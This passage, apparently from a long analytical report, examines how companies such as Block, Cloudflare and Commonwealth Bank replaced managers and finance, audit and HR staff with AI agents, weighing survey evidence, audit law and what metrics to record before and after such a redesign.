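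商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) takes a more favourable view. Block's spending on product development fell 11% to $636 million while gross profit rose, and the article takes this as a sign that AI is filling the gap left by employees. That may be right, but Block was already offering its main lending products before the cut. The effect of a smaller development staff should show up in the products of 2027 and 2028.

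The third quarter also included a $435 million charge for contingencies, restructuring and other items, mostly set aside for legal claims. On the day it published its results, Block disclosed a tentative deal with the US Justice Department worth more than $760 million. According to Law360's *Block Seeks $764M Deal To End DOJ Cash App Fraud Probe*, the department was investigating claims that Block had ignored fraud on Cash App. Radar Digital's *Block expects to pay US$ 764 million in DOJ agreement* (2026) says the case was about controls against money laundering and that the deal would defer prosecution for three years. Two weeks later, Block agreed in principle to pay about $442.5 million to shareholders who had sued it.

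The shareholders' case is not evidence against the redesign, because it covers people who bought shares between February 2020 and August 2024 (secwatch.observer, *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action*, 2026). But it does show how slowly such claims reach a company's accounts, since the shareholders sued in January 2025 and settled almost two years later. If the redesign has weakened Block's checks on lending or fraud, the 2026 results are too early to show it.

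The organisation was also still changing. Dorsey had defended a single large cut in February by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. Block had said that the February restructuring ended in the second quarter, but on 4 November, the day after the results, it told more employees that it was cutting their jobs. Baller Alert, relaying a report by Business Insider, lists Risk Operations and Customer Operations among the departments affected. In its internal notice, Block mentioned better tools for routine tasks and changes to reporting lines, but not AI specifically. The company declined to comment.

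Dorsey is more confident than the figures justify. In *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, Adams (2026) reports him saying that Block now develops and ships products faster, and that other businesses can copy the strategy. He has a commercial reason to say so, because Block has begun selling its internal tools to other companies through its Builderlab platform and expects its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter.

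### Coinbase and GitLab

Other companies have divided up the manager's job differently. *Companies laying off staff this year include Meta, Amazon, and Coinbase* (Koya, 2026) lists the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among the companies cutting staff in 2026. Coinbase has also announced an end to "pure managers", people who manage others but do none of the team's own work. The new role resembles Block's player-coach. Employees still have a manager who can be asked about a decision, but a manager who also writes code may have too little time to know the answer.

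GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, has described a structure of roughly 60 small units with automated approvals. A small unit needs less internal coordination, because eight or ten people can usually tell one another what they are doing. But coordination between units gets harder, since 60 units make 1,770 possible pairs and somebody has to notice which of them need to talk, even though most never will.

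For many requests, automating approval removes a delay and loses nothing of value. A manager who approves every software licence under $500 without reading the request adds only waiting time. Software can apply the same limit at once, and the person who set the limit can defend it. But automation does lose something when an approval depends on judgement. The procurement manager in the motor example asked about the change of auditor because it looked odd, and no spending limit would have prompted that question. A company that automates such approvals has to decide whether the owner of the rule, the unit that made the request or somebody else will answer for a bad approval.

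One advantage of the 60 units over Block's 90-day assignments is that a lasting unit still exists when the consequences of its decisions appear, even if some of its members have changed.

### The player-coach's week

Block and Coinbase both expect managers to do other work as well. Suppose one of these player-coaches spends half of a 40-hour week on coding or design. With eight reports, that leaves two and a half hours for each, compared with five for a full-time manager. With 16 reports, it leaves an hour and a quarter.

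Farach gives two illustrative floors for the time a manager must spend on each report. At 2.4 hours a week, a half-time manager can have eight reports, but at 4.8 hours only four. A company with 4,096 front-line employees would need 1,365 player-coaches on six levels if each had four reports, compared with 585 full-time managers on four levels if each had eight. The player-coaches would spend half their time on other work, so the comparison is less bad than it looks, but the company would not be flatter.

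Dorsey and Botha reply that player-coaches do not spend their days in status meetings, alignment sessions and negotiations over priorities, because the world model keeps people aligned and the DRIs set the priorities. If a manager's meetings took up a third of the week, as Andy Williamson estimated, dropping all of them would free about 13 of the 20 hours the player-coach in this example needs.

Moving priorities to the DRIs helps more, because it removes some of the decisions that made up Farach's floor. But it also splits knowledge that one manager used to have. An engineer might work for two DRIs in one quarter and have a player-coach who assigned neither project. If the engineer misses a deadline, the DRIs know what was late, while the player-coach knows that the engineer was new to the job and should have had help. A person has to hear from both before deciding what to do, because the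 world model can supply the records but can't be held accountable for the decision.

### Earlier flat companies

Technology companies have tried to work without much hierarchy before. Spotify organised its developers into squads, small teams that combined different skills. The shoe retailer Zappos adopted Holacracy, a system that does away with management titles. The games company Valve had no formal hierarchy. Dorsey and Botha report that Spotify moved back towards conventional management as it grew, Zappos lost many employees, and Valve's model proved hard to extend beyond a few hundred people.

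They attribute the failures to a lack of technology. They argue that companies with thousands of people return to hierarchy because nothing else has been able to route enough information, and that AI now can. This is plausible for Valve, because people can keep track of one another informally in a company of a few hundred but not in one of a few thousand. Block has just under 6,000 employees, well above the size at which they say companies revert, so it is a serious test of the idea.

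The explanation fits Zappos less well, because employees can leave for many reasons besides a shortage of information. They may want to know who decides their pay, who will settle an argument with a colleague or how they can be promoted. They could learn a great deal from a world model about what everyone is doing and still not know any of these things.

The essay's history is also a better argument for middle managers than its conclusion suggests. After Napoleon's army defeated Prussia in 1806, reformers created a General Staff of trained officers, which Dorsey and Botha call middle management before the term existed. Scharnhorst, one of the reformers, wanted these officers to make up for the failings of incompetent generals, so they had to recognize bad plans as well as relay messages.

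The AI investor Kai-Fu Lee argues that companies still need middle managers, though their roles must change. Block's design partly supports his view. After Dorsey and Botha gave the information work to software, they still needed people to set priorities, develop staff and handle difficult decisions. Together, a DRI and a player-coach do much of what a good middle manager did, except for the status reports.

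Their disagreement with Lee is therefore narrower than the size of Block's cuts suggests. Dorsey and Botha write that a company needs no "permanent" layer of middle managers, and they would rather assign people to problems and then move them on. This suits a problem that ends, such as finding out why merchants are leaving, but a loan or a supply contract can outlast the assignment. When the motors fail in March, the operations director needs to find the person who chose the manufacturer, who must still be involved enough in the contract to act.

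## Handing finance, legal, HR and audit work to agents

Block set out mainly to replace managers, while Cloudflare aimed its cuts at a wider group that included finance, legal and internal audit. In May 2026, Cloudflare told more than 1,100 employees that they were losing their jobs, on the same day it reported record quarterly revenue of $639.8 million, up 34% from a year earlier. In *Building for the future*, their email to staff, founders Prince and Zatlyn say they were redesigning every process, team and role for AI agents. They deny that they were cutting costs or judging anyone's performance.

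Two weeks later Matthew Prince explained in the Wall Street Journal how he had chosen whom to cut. He sorted employees into builders (who create products), sellers (who sell them) and "measurers" (who do everything else). He believes AI can now measure a company in more detail than the best employees could. He considers builders safe because he would hire as many engineers as he could find if AI made each of them ten times as productive. He thinks sellers are safe too, because customers like to buy from people they trust. The Stack quotes a post in which he says the cuts affected very few engineers or customer-facing salespeople.

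Prince's reasoning about engineers could also apply to auditors. If software lets one auditor examine ten times as many risks, a company could keep all its auditors and examine far more. Prince wants more auditing with fewer people, presumably because customers pay for products and not for audits. *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* (Angelo, 2026) cites a study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that AI could in theory do most tasks in finance, law and management, as well as most tasks of engineers and sales representatives. AI's capabilities therefore don't distinguish the two groups.

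### The evidence for Cloudflare's cuts

HR Reporter's *Who did I decide to replace with AI?* reports that, according to Prince, Cloudflare's audit team used to examine a handful of risk areas each quarter, and the company is moving to a system in which AI audits every business risk continuously. Prince also said the company closes its books faster. survival8's *Cloudflare's AI-Powered Layoffs* (2026), a blogger's summary of Prince's article, adds that the company makes fewer mistakes and catches errors more reliably. If Cloudflare was still "moving to" continuous auditing two weeks after the layoffs, it cut the jobs before the new system was fully in place.

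The founders' email gives one number in support, a rise of more than 600% in Cloudflare's use of AI over three months. That rise probably started from a low base. Sam Rhea, Cloudflare's chief information officer, recalls in *How we’re rethinking work at Cloudflare with Cloudflare OS* that the company was cautious throughout 2025 and used AI mostly for chat and routine code. The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Prince says builders and sellers are safe* makes the more basic objection that using AI more is not the same as replacing people with it. It finds no hard evidence that AI has taken over, or could take over, the work of 1,100 employees. Cloudflare could provide some evidence by publishing how many days it took to close the books before and after the cuts, and how many errors its outside auditor found.

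Rhea estimates that sales staff saved more than 10,000 hours in a month on tasks such as planning territories and writing proposals, which is about what 60 people work in that time. But Prince considers sales jobs safe, and Rhea gives no such estimate for finance or audit.

Rhea also describes how much human work went into automating office chores at Cloudflare. The company invited employees to send unwanted tasks to a "magic AI email bot". A small team secretly answered the emails with the help of AI tools, over thousands of sessions, until they knew which chores came up often enough to automate. Rhea calls the job miserable, but it gave Cloudflare a record of what support work people wanted done, which a company can't get from job titles.

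Cloudflare also had financial reasons for the cuts. The Decoder points to a first-quarter operating loss of $62 million and a fall in gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service) from 75.9% to 71.2%. At the old margin, Cloudflare would have kept about $30 million more that quarter. Its workforce had also grown from 3,682 to 5,156 in two years, and the cuts reversed about three quarters of that growth. Angelo quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that large companies are overstaffed and that AI gives them a "silver bullet excuse". The Decoder accepts that Prince may still have counted on real gains from AI.

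### The engineering figures

A later figure seems to confirm that Cloudflare moved money from measurers to builders. The Next Web's *Cloudflare cut 1,100 jobs and then grew its engineering team* (2026) reports that the company's engineering headcount rose 45%, from 1,308 to 1,894, in the weeks after the cuts. The bank BNP Paribas took the counts from LinkedIn profiles, and Prince reportedly confirmed them to Business Insider.

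However, the article doesn't date either count. It appeared on 27 June, about seven weeks after the cuts. If the first count dates from early May, Cloudflare gained more than 80 engineers a week. If it dates from a year earlier, much of the growth came before the cuts and is weak evidence of their effect.

Interns may explain part of the rise, since those who write code may well call themselves software engineers on LinkedIn. Prince said that Cloudflare had hired 1,111 interns for the summer, and Cloudflare's *One year later* (2026) counts more than 750 across 48 teams by October. Cloudflare expects to offer most of the interns permanent jobs, so the growth may turn out to be real, but a summer count would include those who leave in September.

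MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's third-quarter revenue rose 39% to $782.5 million, the fastest growth in nearly four years, driven by demand for protection against automated AI. dpa-AFX's *Cloudflare Q3 Loss Widens* (2026) reports a net loss of $34.1 million. Cloudflare can evidently grow without the people it let go. But revenue is a poor test of whether the company still catches its own errors, because customers don't buy less when an internal control stops working.

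### Farrell's objection

Prince says he took his idea from *The Practice of Management*, a 1954 book by Peter Drucker. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *AI Isn't Management. Try Explaining That to Matthew Prince*, published in Programmable Mutter, that Prince misread it. Drucker made measuring part of every manager's job, not the work of a separate group. The other four parts were setting objectives, organising, motivating and developing people. Managers were supposed to use the measurements to improve their own work. Prince, by contrast, writes that as chief executive he has never had better tools to see how the business is performing and to identify its "rising stars".

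Running a business means balancing goals that have no common scale, such as this year's profit and the safety of a product, and Drucker thought that no formula could replace judgement in balancing them. Farrell's practical worry is that a company that labels managers as measurers and replaces them may find out later that they were also making such judgements. Farrell allows that Prince may have chosen more carefully than his article suggests.

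Farrell is persuasive about Drucker, but Drucker's views in 1954 can't settle what AI agents can do now. Drucker also partly supports Prince. He wrote that what accountants call overhead includes a company's most productive people, but may also include expensive staff needed only because the company is badly organised. The objection is strongest where staff must judge whether to believe the people in charge, because software that serves those people is a doubtful substitute.

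Drucker describes a company whose control section audited every unit and sent the results only to the president, who then confronted the managers with them. The managers began to run their units to look good in the audits. Drucker complained that the managers never received the findings they could have used. Another weakness was that nobody audited the president.

### Why control functions are different

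Most support work has a user who notices when it goes wrong. An employee whose pay is short will complain, and so will a salesperson whose contract is stuck with the lawyers. Control functions such as audit lack this protection, because the people they check may benefit if the check fails. They therefore need staff who can challenge executives without losing their jobs.

In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, was looking into entries that recorded ordinary running costs as investments, which made the company look far more profitable than it was. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief, asked her to postpone the audit. Cooper had good reason to be careful, since she reported partly to him, but she went instead to the chair of the audit committee, the outside directors who oversee the accounts. WorldCom soon admitted to misstating $3.8 billion, and Congress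 passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about a month later.

### What the law still demands

The New York Stock Exchange, where Cloudflare listed its shares in 2019, requires listed American companies to have an internal audit function (Listed Company Manual, Section 303A.07). The function must give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and controls. A company may outsource the work to anyone except its outside auditor. The rule sets no minimum number of staff, so a company could probably give agents nearly all of the testing. But the audit committee must meet separately with the internal auditors, or with the other personnel responsible for the function, so at least one person has to know the work well enough to discuss it without management present.

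Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 and withdrew it after companies objected. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act applies to companies listed on both exchanges. It requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year and publish its conclusion, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give an opinion too. A control is any step that prevents or catches errors in the accounts, such as a second signature on large contracts. Management can't call the controls effective if they have a material weakness, a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility that an error big enough to matter to investors would get through.

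Suppose the kitchen appliance maker counts the procurement manager's signature as one of its controls. A tester can take 25 contracts from across the year and look for the signature and for evidence that the manager read the file, such as the question about the change of auditor. If an agent approves the contracts, the tester has to find out what the agent checked and whether it applied the same standard throughout the year.

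Under American auditing standards, auditors who have tested an automated control in conventional software can largely rely on that test in later years if the program has not changed and the company restricts who can change it. This approach suits AI agents poorly, because an agent can give different answers to the same question and its vendor may update the underlying model. The company therefore has to use some of its salary savings to record which model version and instructions the agent used, and to retest the agent after each change.

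Neither rule prevents a company from using agents for finance or audit. The duties stay with management, the board and the outside auditor, and senior executives must also personally certify the accounts. They all still need as much evidence as before, even if the company cuts the staff who used to gather it.

### Checking every payment

The case for continuous auditing is still good. Suppose the appliance maker makes 50,000 payments a year and ten go to a fake supplier. An auditor who examines 60 payments at random has about a 1.2% chance of picking at least one of the ten. Auditors improve these odds by choosing payments that look risky, but competent fraudsters try to make their payments look ordinary. Sampling works much better for common failures. If 5% of payments lacked proper approval, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of these about 95% of the time.

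An agent could check all 50,000 payments against the contracts, delivery records and bank details, mostly before the money leaves. Companies have run automatic checks for decades, but with fixed rules, such as flagging two invoices with the same number. An agent can also read a contract and notice that an invoice charges for a service the contract includes free.

The difficulty is the number of false alarms. If the agent flags nine of the ten fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones, someone must investigate about 509 cases to find nine frauds. At half an hour each, that takes one person more than six weeks. If the agent flags only 0.1% of honest payments, the work falls to about 30 hours. The value of checking everything therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which Cloudflare has not published for its audits.

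It has published something similar for its software. Rhea reports that agents reviewing engineers' work flagged nearly 250,000 potential problems in four months, or about 2,000 a day, and blocked 16,000 proposed code changes. An engineer can usually fix a flagged line and resubmit it, but an audit finding may require someone to question a director about a payment to a relative.

Agents can also check only what is in the records. If a buyer and a warehouse clerk invent a delivery together, they can produce a matching order, receipt and invoice, and an auditor would have to visit the warehouse to discover that the goods aren't there. A company gets the most from continuous checking if it uses some of the time saved for such visits and for interviews. Cooper's team also found much of its evidence by searching WorldCom's accounting system. An agent might have flagged the suspicious entries soon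 after someone made them, but a person still had to refuse when Sullivan asked for a delay.

### Can management's agent audit management?

Prince describes AI systems as "independent", which is true in the sense that they can work for hours without supervision. In auditing, though, independence means that the people under audit can't decide what the auditor examines or what happens to the findings.

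Suppose the appliance maker's finance director sets up the audit agent and tells it to ignore payments below $50,000 and to treat anything she has approved as authorised. Both instructions sound reasonable because they reduce false alarms, but they also let her send $49,000 to a friend's company every month. The agent will accurately report that it found nothing within its instructions. She could give a human auditor the same instructions, but the auditor might wonder about them and mention them to the audit committee. If she fired the auditor, people would ask why, which they may not do if she changes an agent's settings.

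In some respects an agent is more independent than a human auditor. Auditors whose pay depends on the finance director are often less independent than they appear on the organisation chart. The finance director can't threaten an agent's bonus or offer it a better job, and the agent will examine the chief executive's expenses as readily as a clerk's.

An audit agent could be reasonably independent of management, but the audit committee would have to decide what it tests, approve changes to its instructions and receive its findings directly. Someone outside the finance department would also need to plant false payments occasionally and check whether the agent reports them. Building the agent on a different model from the one that processes the payments would help, because two copies of the same model may misread an invoice in the same way.

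Audit committees can't do all this alone. Their members are part-time directors who meet several times a year, and few could tell whether a change to an agent's instructions was innocent. They would need a small staff of their own who understand both accounting and AI. That staff would still be an internal audit department, though perhaps much smaller than before.

Outside auditors can use internal auditors' work to reduce their own testing, but must first judge how competent and objective those auditors are. They have less reason to rely on an audit agent run by the finance department, so the company may pay higher audit fees for the extra testing.

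### Lawyers, HR and Moderna

Some lawyers have a legal duty to challenge management. Rules under section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act apply to lawyers, including in-house lawyers, who represent a company before the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. If they find evidence of a serious violation, they must report it to the chief legal officer, and then to the audit committee or the board if they get no adequate response. An agent that reviews contracts has no such duty. If it finds a suspicious side agreement, the rules don't require anyone to report it until one of these lawyers learns of it.

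HR departments both support employees and act as a check on management. An agent can answer questions about parental leave well if somebody keeps the policy up to date. When HR investigates a complaint against a senior manager, the employee who complained needs to believe that the investigator is free to find against the manager.

The drug company Moderna has put HR and technology under one executive. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Moderna did this partly because of a partnership with OpenAI, and that it was turning to AI for HR support and some junior roles. An executive who can both hire people and build agents is well placed to decide which should do a job, while separate departments might each defend their own budget.

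Merging the HR and technology departments also removes a possible source of objections. If an agent that ranks employees for promotion kept placing people who took parental leave near the bottom, a separate HR chief could demand that the technology department fix it or switch it off. At a company organised like Moderna, both departments answer to the executive who chose the agent. Nolan reports no such case at Moderna, and a company can guard against one by letting employees appeal to someone outside the merged department.

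Companies may gradually end up with the same arrangement without a formal merger. In TechTarget's *Cloudflare's AI pivot* (2026), Adam MaGill, chief information security officer at the outsourcing company Concentrix, says that responsibility for managing objectives may move from department heads to IT as agents take on more work. An IT department can keep an agent running and secure, but it usually can't judge whether the agent has applied a tax rule or an employment policy correctly.

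### A bank that reversed its cuts

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, tried to replace support staff with a voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks. It announced in July that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

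In August the bank apologised and let the employees keep their jobs. It admitted that its assessment had left out relevant business considerations and that the jobs were not redundant. Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, so the overtime was evidence against the bank's claim. According to HR Reporter, a Chinese court has gone further and ruled that employers can't dismiss or demote staff solely to replace them with AI.

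The bank seems to have counted the calls its bot handled without tracking the total number of calls. It discovered the problem quickly because customers were waiting on the phone. A company that replaces too many of its internal auditors has no waiting customers to alert it, so it may not notice the problem until its outside auditor fails a control or a fraud comes to light.

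## Checking what the redesign has changed

Block, Cloudflare and Commonwealth Bank made the news because they cut jobs. Companies that give their managers an AI agent and dismiss nobody rarely make the news, so news stories can't show how common job cuts are or whether AI usually causes them. Several studies cover hundreds or thousands of companies, and their results seem contradictory unless you consider which companies the researchers asked.

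### How often companies cut jobs because of AI

The broadest survey comes from the US Census Bureau. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyse its results for November 2025 to January 2026 in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The bureau sampled about 1.2 million American businesses, and roughly 117,000 (10%) replied. Some 18% used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. Of these, 66% used it only to help people do tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Just 2% of firms reported AI-related decreases in employment. Sourcing, the function that would buy the appliance maker's motors, was among those where businesses used AI least.

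These results are compatible with thousands of layoffs, because the 2% is a share of firms and most firms are small. In an economy with 980 firms of ten employees each and 20 firms of 5,000 each, if only the large firms cut staff, each by a fifth, then 2% of firms would have cut jobs but about 18% of all jobs would be gone. The answers also predate the cuts at Block and Cloudflare.

Bonney and colleagues also found that firms using AI in more functions or making larger operational investments in it were more likely to report decreases in employment. Employees' use of AI for single tasks, such as writing, was not linked to decreases after accounting for those two factors. Cloudflare, which says it is redesigning every process for agents, is therefore the kind of company where cuts are most likely. The link doesn't prove that AI causes the cuts, because a company that wants to save money may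 both install AI widely and dismiss people.

Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to executives, surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. About 80% reported workforce reductions, far more than the 2% in the Census survey. But Gartner included only companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that were already testing or using AI agents or other automation, and very few of the businesses in the Census survey would have qualified. Gartner also found that companies with high returns on the technology had cut staff about as often as those with modest or negative returns, so the cuts do not seem to explain the returns.

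Payment records give yet another result. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched 21,559 American firms' spending on AI with employment histories from online profiles. Two of the three researchers work at Ramp, which processes the payments. The three compared firms that had started paying for AI with similar firms that started later. Over two years, headcount at the third of adopters that spent the most per employee grew by 10.2% relative to the later adopters. Headcount at the rest did not change detectably.

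The number of managers at those heavy users rose by about 7%, but managers' share of the workforce fell by 1.5 percentage points because the firms hired junior staff faster. A company can therefore report a smaller proportion of managers without removing any. However, these firms averaged only 27 employees before they adopted AI, and many were already growing quickly. In three of the 11 earlier months that the researchers checked, the firms' headcount differed detectably from that of the comparison firms. The study provides little evidence about what happens when a company with 10,000 employees removes a level of management.

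### Fewer managers, for several reasons

The management cuts that Korn Ferry measured happened before April 2025, when few companies had agents that could do a manager's work. Its survey found that 41% of employees had seen their companies cut management layers. The respondents worked in ten countries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Senior leaders shoulder weight of middle management cuts*. Lazarus (2025) reported the finding that April in *Executives are drowning. Blame the vanishing middle management layer*, and Goldman cited it in June 2026 alongside examples of AI agents. Korn Ferry's own explanation was that middle managers are often the first to go when companies need to reduce labour costs, according to Hunt Scanlon's *Power Shift*.

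Korn Ferry (2026) surveyed more than 16,000 people in 11 countries the following year and got 42%, one point higher. The new figure refers to management roles and the old one to layers, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But Gartner forecast that spending on AI agent software would more than double in 2026, and if agents were behind most of the cuts, one would expect a larger rise. Korn Ferry's press release also presents the 42% as a share of organisations, although the survey asked individuals. A company with 100,000 employees is much more likely to appear in such a survey, perhaps several times, than a company with 50.

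The average number of people reporting to each American manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, according to data from the polling company Gallup in Harter's *Span of Control*. The median stayed at five or six, so the typical manager's team did not grow. Harter attributes the rise largely to teams of 25 or more people, whose share of all teams grew by two percentage points. A few very large teams are enough to produce such a change. If two managers in every hundred went from six reports to 60, the average would rise by about 1.1 and the median would stay the same.

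Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, writes that the data suggest AI is "both the cause and justification" for these wider spans. He says the average span has nearly doubled since 2013, whereas Harter puts the increase at nearly 50%. On Harter's figures, the average was about eight in 2013 and roughly two thirds of the rise had happened by 2024, so companies were widening spans long before they had AI agents. Harter attributes the recent growth in large teams to companies merging or removing management jobs, and he mentions AI only as a source of uncertainty about the future.

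*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) comes closer to testing whether AI makes companies flatter. Ewens and Giroud used online résumés to work out the levels of management at more than 3,100 listed American companies between 2016 and 2023. If people regularly move from one job title to another and seldom move back, the second title probably ranks higher, but if they move in both directions, the two are probably at the same level. The average company had ten levels.

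Companies that advertised more jobs requiring AI skills tended to lose levels. This held for all four measures of AI hiring the researchers used, but the results were significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce a link this strong about one time in ten. Ewens and Giroud say their tests lack statistical power because the number of levels at most companies changed little in these years. Nearly all the data also predate AI agents. The finding makes it plausible that AI flattens companies, but it doesn't show how much of the flattening in 2026 is due to agents.

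### Gartner's forecast for 2026

Gartner (2024) predicted that, through 2026, 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and eliminate more than half of their middle management positions. The deadline is weeks away. None of these surveys counts middle managers replaced with AI, but the Census figures make the forecast look far too high for American businesses. Only 18% of them used AI in any function at the start of 2026, and 22% expected to be using it within six months. The forecast would require nearly all of these AI users to have eliminated more than half of their middle management positions, yet only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment at all.

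Gartner may have had larger organisations in mind. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. For the prediction to hold among these firms, about one in three of those users would have to have made such a cut. That is possible in principle, but earlier software had a far smaller effect. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* examined 3,017 listed companies from 2010 to 2019 and found that those that adopted software for coordinating work reduced their managerial intensity, a measure of their reliance on managers, by 3%. AI agents can do much more than that software, but Gartner predicted an effect more than 16 times as large within about two years.

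Gartner also warned in 2024 that additional direct reports might overwhelm the remaining managers and that junior staff might miss out on mentoring, and these warnings have proved more accurate than the number it predicted.

### The managers who remain

*AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers*, a Harvard Business School Publishing article reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, draws on 18 interviews with partners, managers and junior consultants at two large consulting firms. Desk research that had once taken days took juniors 30 minutes, and they moved on to interpreting data and joining strategy discussions. Partners promised clients faster work from smaller teams. The managers in between had to check AI-generated work for errors, teach juniors how to use the tools and record what worked, while their formal responsibilities and client deadlines stayed the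 same.

In firms with no common standard, each manager decided alone when AI output was good enough to show a client. This makes it harder to hold anyone accountable later. If a client receives a bad analysis, the partner can ask whether the manager checked it, but can't say which check the manager should have done.

Eighteen interviews can't show how common this is, and the article's typical manager is a composite of several people. But the account fits Xu and colleagues' model, in which experts can get busier before AI saves them any time. The account also suggests companies can prevent some of the overload. On the teams that coped better, senior leaders had temporarily lowered the share of hours that staff had to bill to clients, and employees could search a shared collection of tools, examples and rules.

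Larger surveys confirm that managers are struggling, though they don't show whether AI is the reason. In Korn Ferry's 2026 survey, 55% of the remaining managers said they were exhausted. Gallup found that the share of managers worldwide who were engaged in their work fell nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025, to 22%.

Harter reports that in Gallup's American study, 97% of managers did some work of their own besides managing, and the median manager spent 40% of their time on it. Managers who spent more than 40% were less engaged, and the gap grew with the size of their teams. A player-coach at Block who codes for half the week is already above 40%, even before the company adds people to their team.

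AI could compensate if it took over enough coordination. Frequent AI users told Gallup that they now spend less time writing and looking things up, but most had noticed no difference in collaboration. Those responses come from employees in general, many of whom use chatbots rather than agents, so they may not describe a company like Block, where software tracks the work.

Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, looked at what separates employees who benefit from AI from those who don't. He used a Gallup panel that surveyed more than 30,000 American employees repeatedly from 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, so he could follow the same people as their AI use changed and as they switched jobs. Frequent use was associated with more burnout and almost no difference in engagement when the company had no clear strategy, but tended to be associated with less burnout and more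 engagement when it had one.

"Clear strategy" here means that employees said their organisation had one. Employees were more likely to say so if they trusted their leaders and received feedback that helped them develop. Makridis infers that they learn the strategy more from how managers behave than from a policy document. Good managers might therefore explain both why the strategy seemed clear and why burnout was lower. Whether or not they do, a company that removes managers to make room for agents may lose the people who made the agents useful.

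Managers also influence whether a company adopts AI. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports an experiment in which 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain watched one of three randomly assigned videos, about AI's productivity benefits, AI replacing workers, or an unrelated topic. Those who watched the video about replacement were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less willing to adopt AI or argue for it. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a manager from the middle of the group to about a third of the way up from the bottom. These managers also planned for slightly fewer staff, so they did not intend to keep people in place of AI. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, though it made managers who knew little about AI more willing to argue for it.

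Because the researchers assigned the videos at random, the videos very likely caused the difference between the groups. But the researchers measured only what managers said they intended to do. A company that attributes its layoffs to AI gives its remaining managers much the same message as the second video. Korn Ferry's *Workforce 2026* (2026) reports that 55% of first-level managers in the United States already expect AI or other technology to replace their role within three years, compared with 30% of employees who manage nobody. Managers who expect to be replaced have little reason to tell the company which of their tasks an agent could do.

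### Skills that companies stopped asking for

Companies' job advertisements show which kinds of coordination they expected to need less. *Skill Deprioritization*, a paper in Management Science, covers 1,820 listed American companies in the 12 months before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers identified 657 skills related to organising work and counted the advertisements that mentioned them. They compared 966 companies in industries highly exposed to language models with 854 in less exposed industries.

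| Skill | Change in advertisements, relative to less exposed companies | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing work into tasks | −23% | Yes |
| Monitoring employees' performance | −23% | Yes |
| Coordinating people and teams | −21% | Yes |
| Solving unexpected operational problems | −19% | Yes |
| Resolving conflicts | −20% | No |
| Matching tasks to people and tools | −9% | No |

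According to the paper, the last two rows suggest that companies still rely on human judgement for such work. But the data can't show whether companies treated conflict resolution differently. Its estimated fall is about as large as the one for coordination, and so imprecise that the true change could be anything from a fall of 38% to a rise of 3%. If the exposed industries also slowed their hiring in 2023 for other reasons, such as higher interest rates, that would have reduced most of the counts.

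The researchers treat the results as early signals of what companies expected from AI, not as proof that the companies had reorganised. For a company that plans to use agents, the most worrying change is the fall in demand for people who solve operational problems, whose skills include tracing a fault to its root cause. An appliance maker that stops hiring such people can run well for years while its agents make few mistakes, and then have nobody who can work out why an agent chose a bankrupt manufacturer.

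### What to record before and after

To know what its redesign has changed, a company needs figures from before the redesign began. It should start recording them several months ahead, while the people who know how the old process worked are still there. The consultancy Deloitte proposes judging the removal of management levels by faster decisions, less rework and stable quality. These measures are sensible, but a company could do well on all of them and still have nobody who can explain a particular decision.

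| What to record | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time to a decision | Days from request to decision, for the median case and the slowest tenth |
| Rework | Decisions that somebody had to reopen or correct |
| Errors found late | Errors that came to light after the decision took effect |
| Decisions with no identifiable owner | Decisions in a random sample that no employee can both explain and change |
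| Time spent checking | Hours that managers and specialists spend on agents' output |
| Total workload | All incoming requests, plus overtime and work passed to other teams |
| Team sizes | The median, the number of teams above 25, and the time managers spend on their own projects |
| Strain | Burnout and resignations, team by team |

This list deliberately leaves out time saved. Gartner (2026), which surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries, argues that measuring time saved misses the real value of AI. It can also hide extra work. If an agent saves each of ten buyers three hours a week but their manager spends 12 more hours checking its work, the buyers will report 30 hours saved, while the company has gained only 18. Commonwealth Bank's count of the calls its bot had handled seems to have had the same flaw.

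Late errors are hard to count for two reasons. They take time to appear, so the months just after a redesign will look better than the months before it. The appliance maker can correct for this by giving every decision the same time for errors to emerge, such as six months from signing. A company with fewer checkers also finds fewer errors, so a fall in reported errors may mean that more are being missed. The same outside reviewer should therefore examine a random sample of decisions from each period without knowing, as far as the files allow, which period they come from. The samples need to be large. A rise from four errors to eight could easily be chance in samples of 200 contracts, but a rise from 40 to 80 in samples of 2,000 is unlikely to be.

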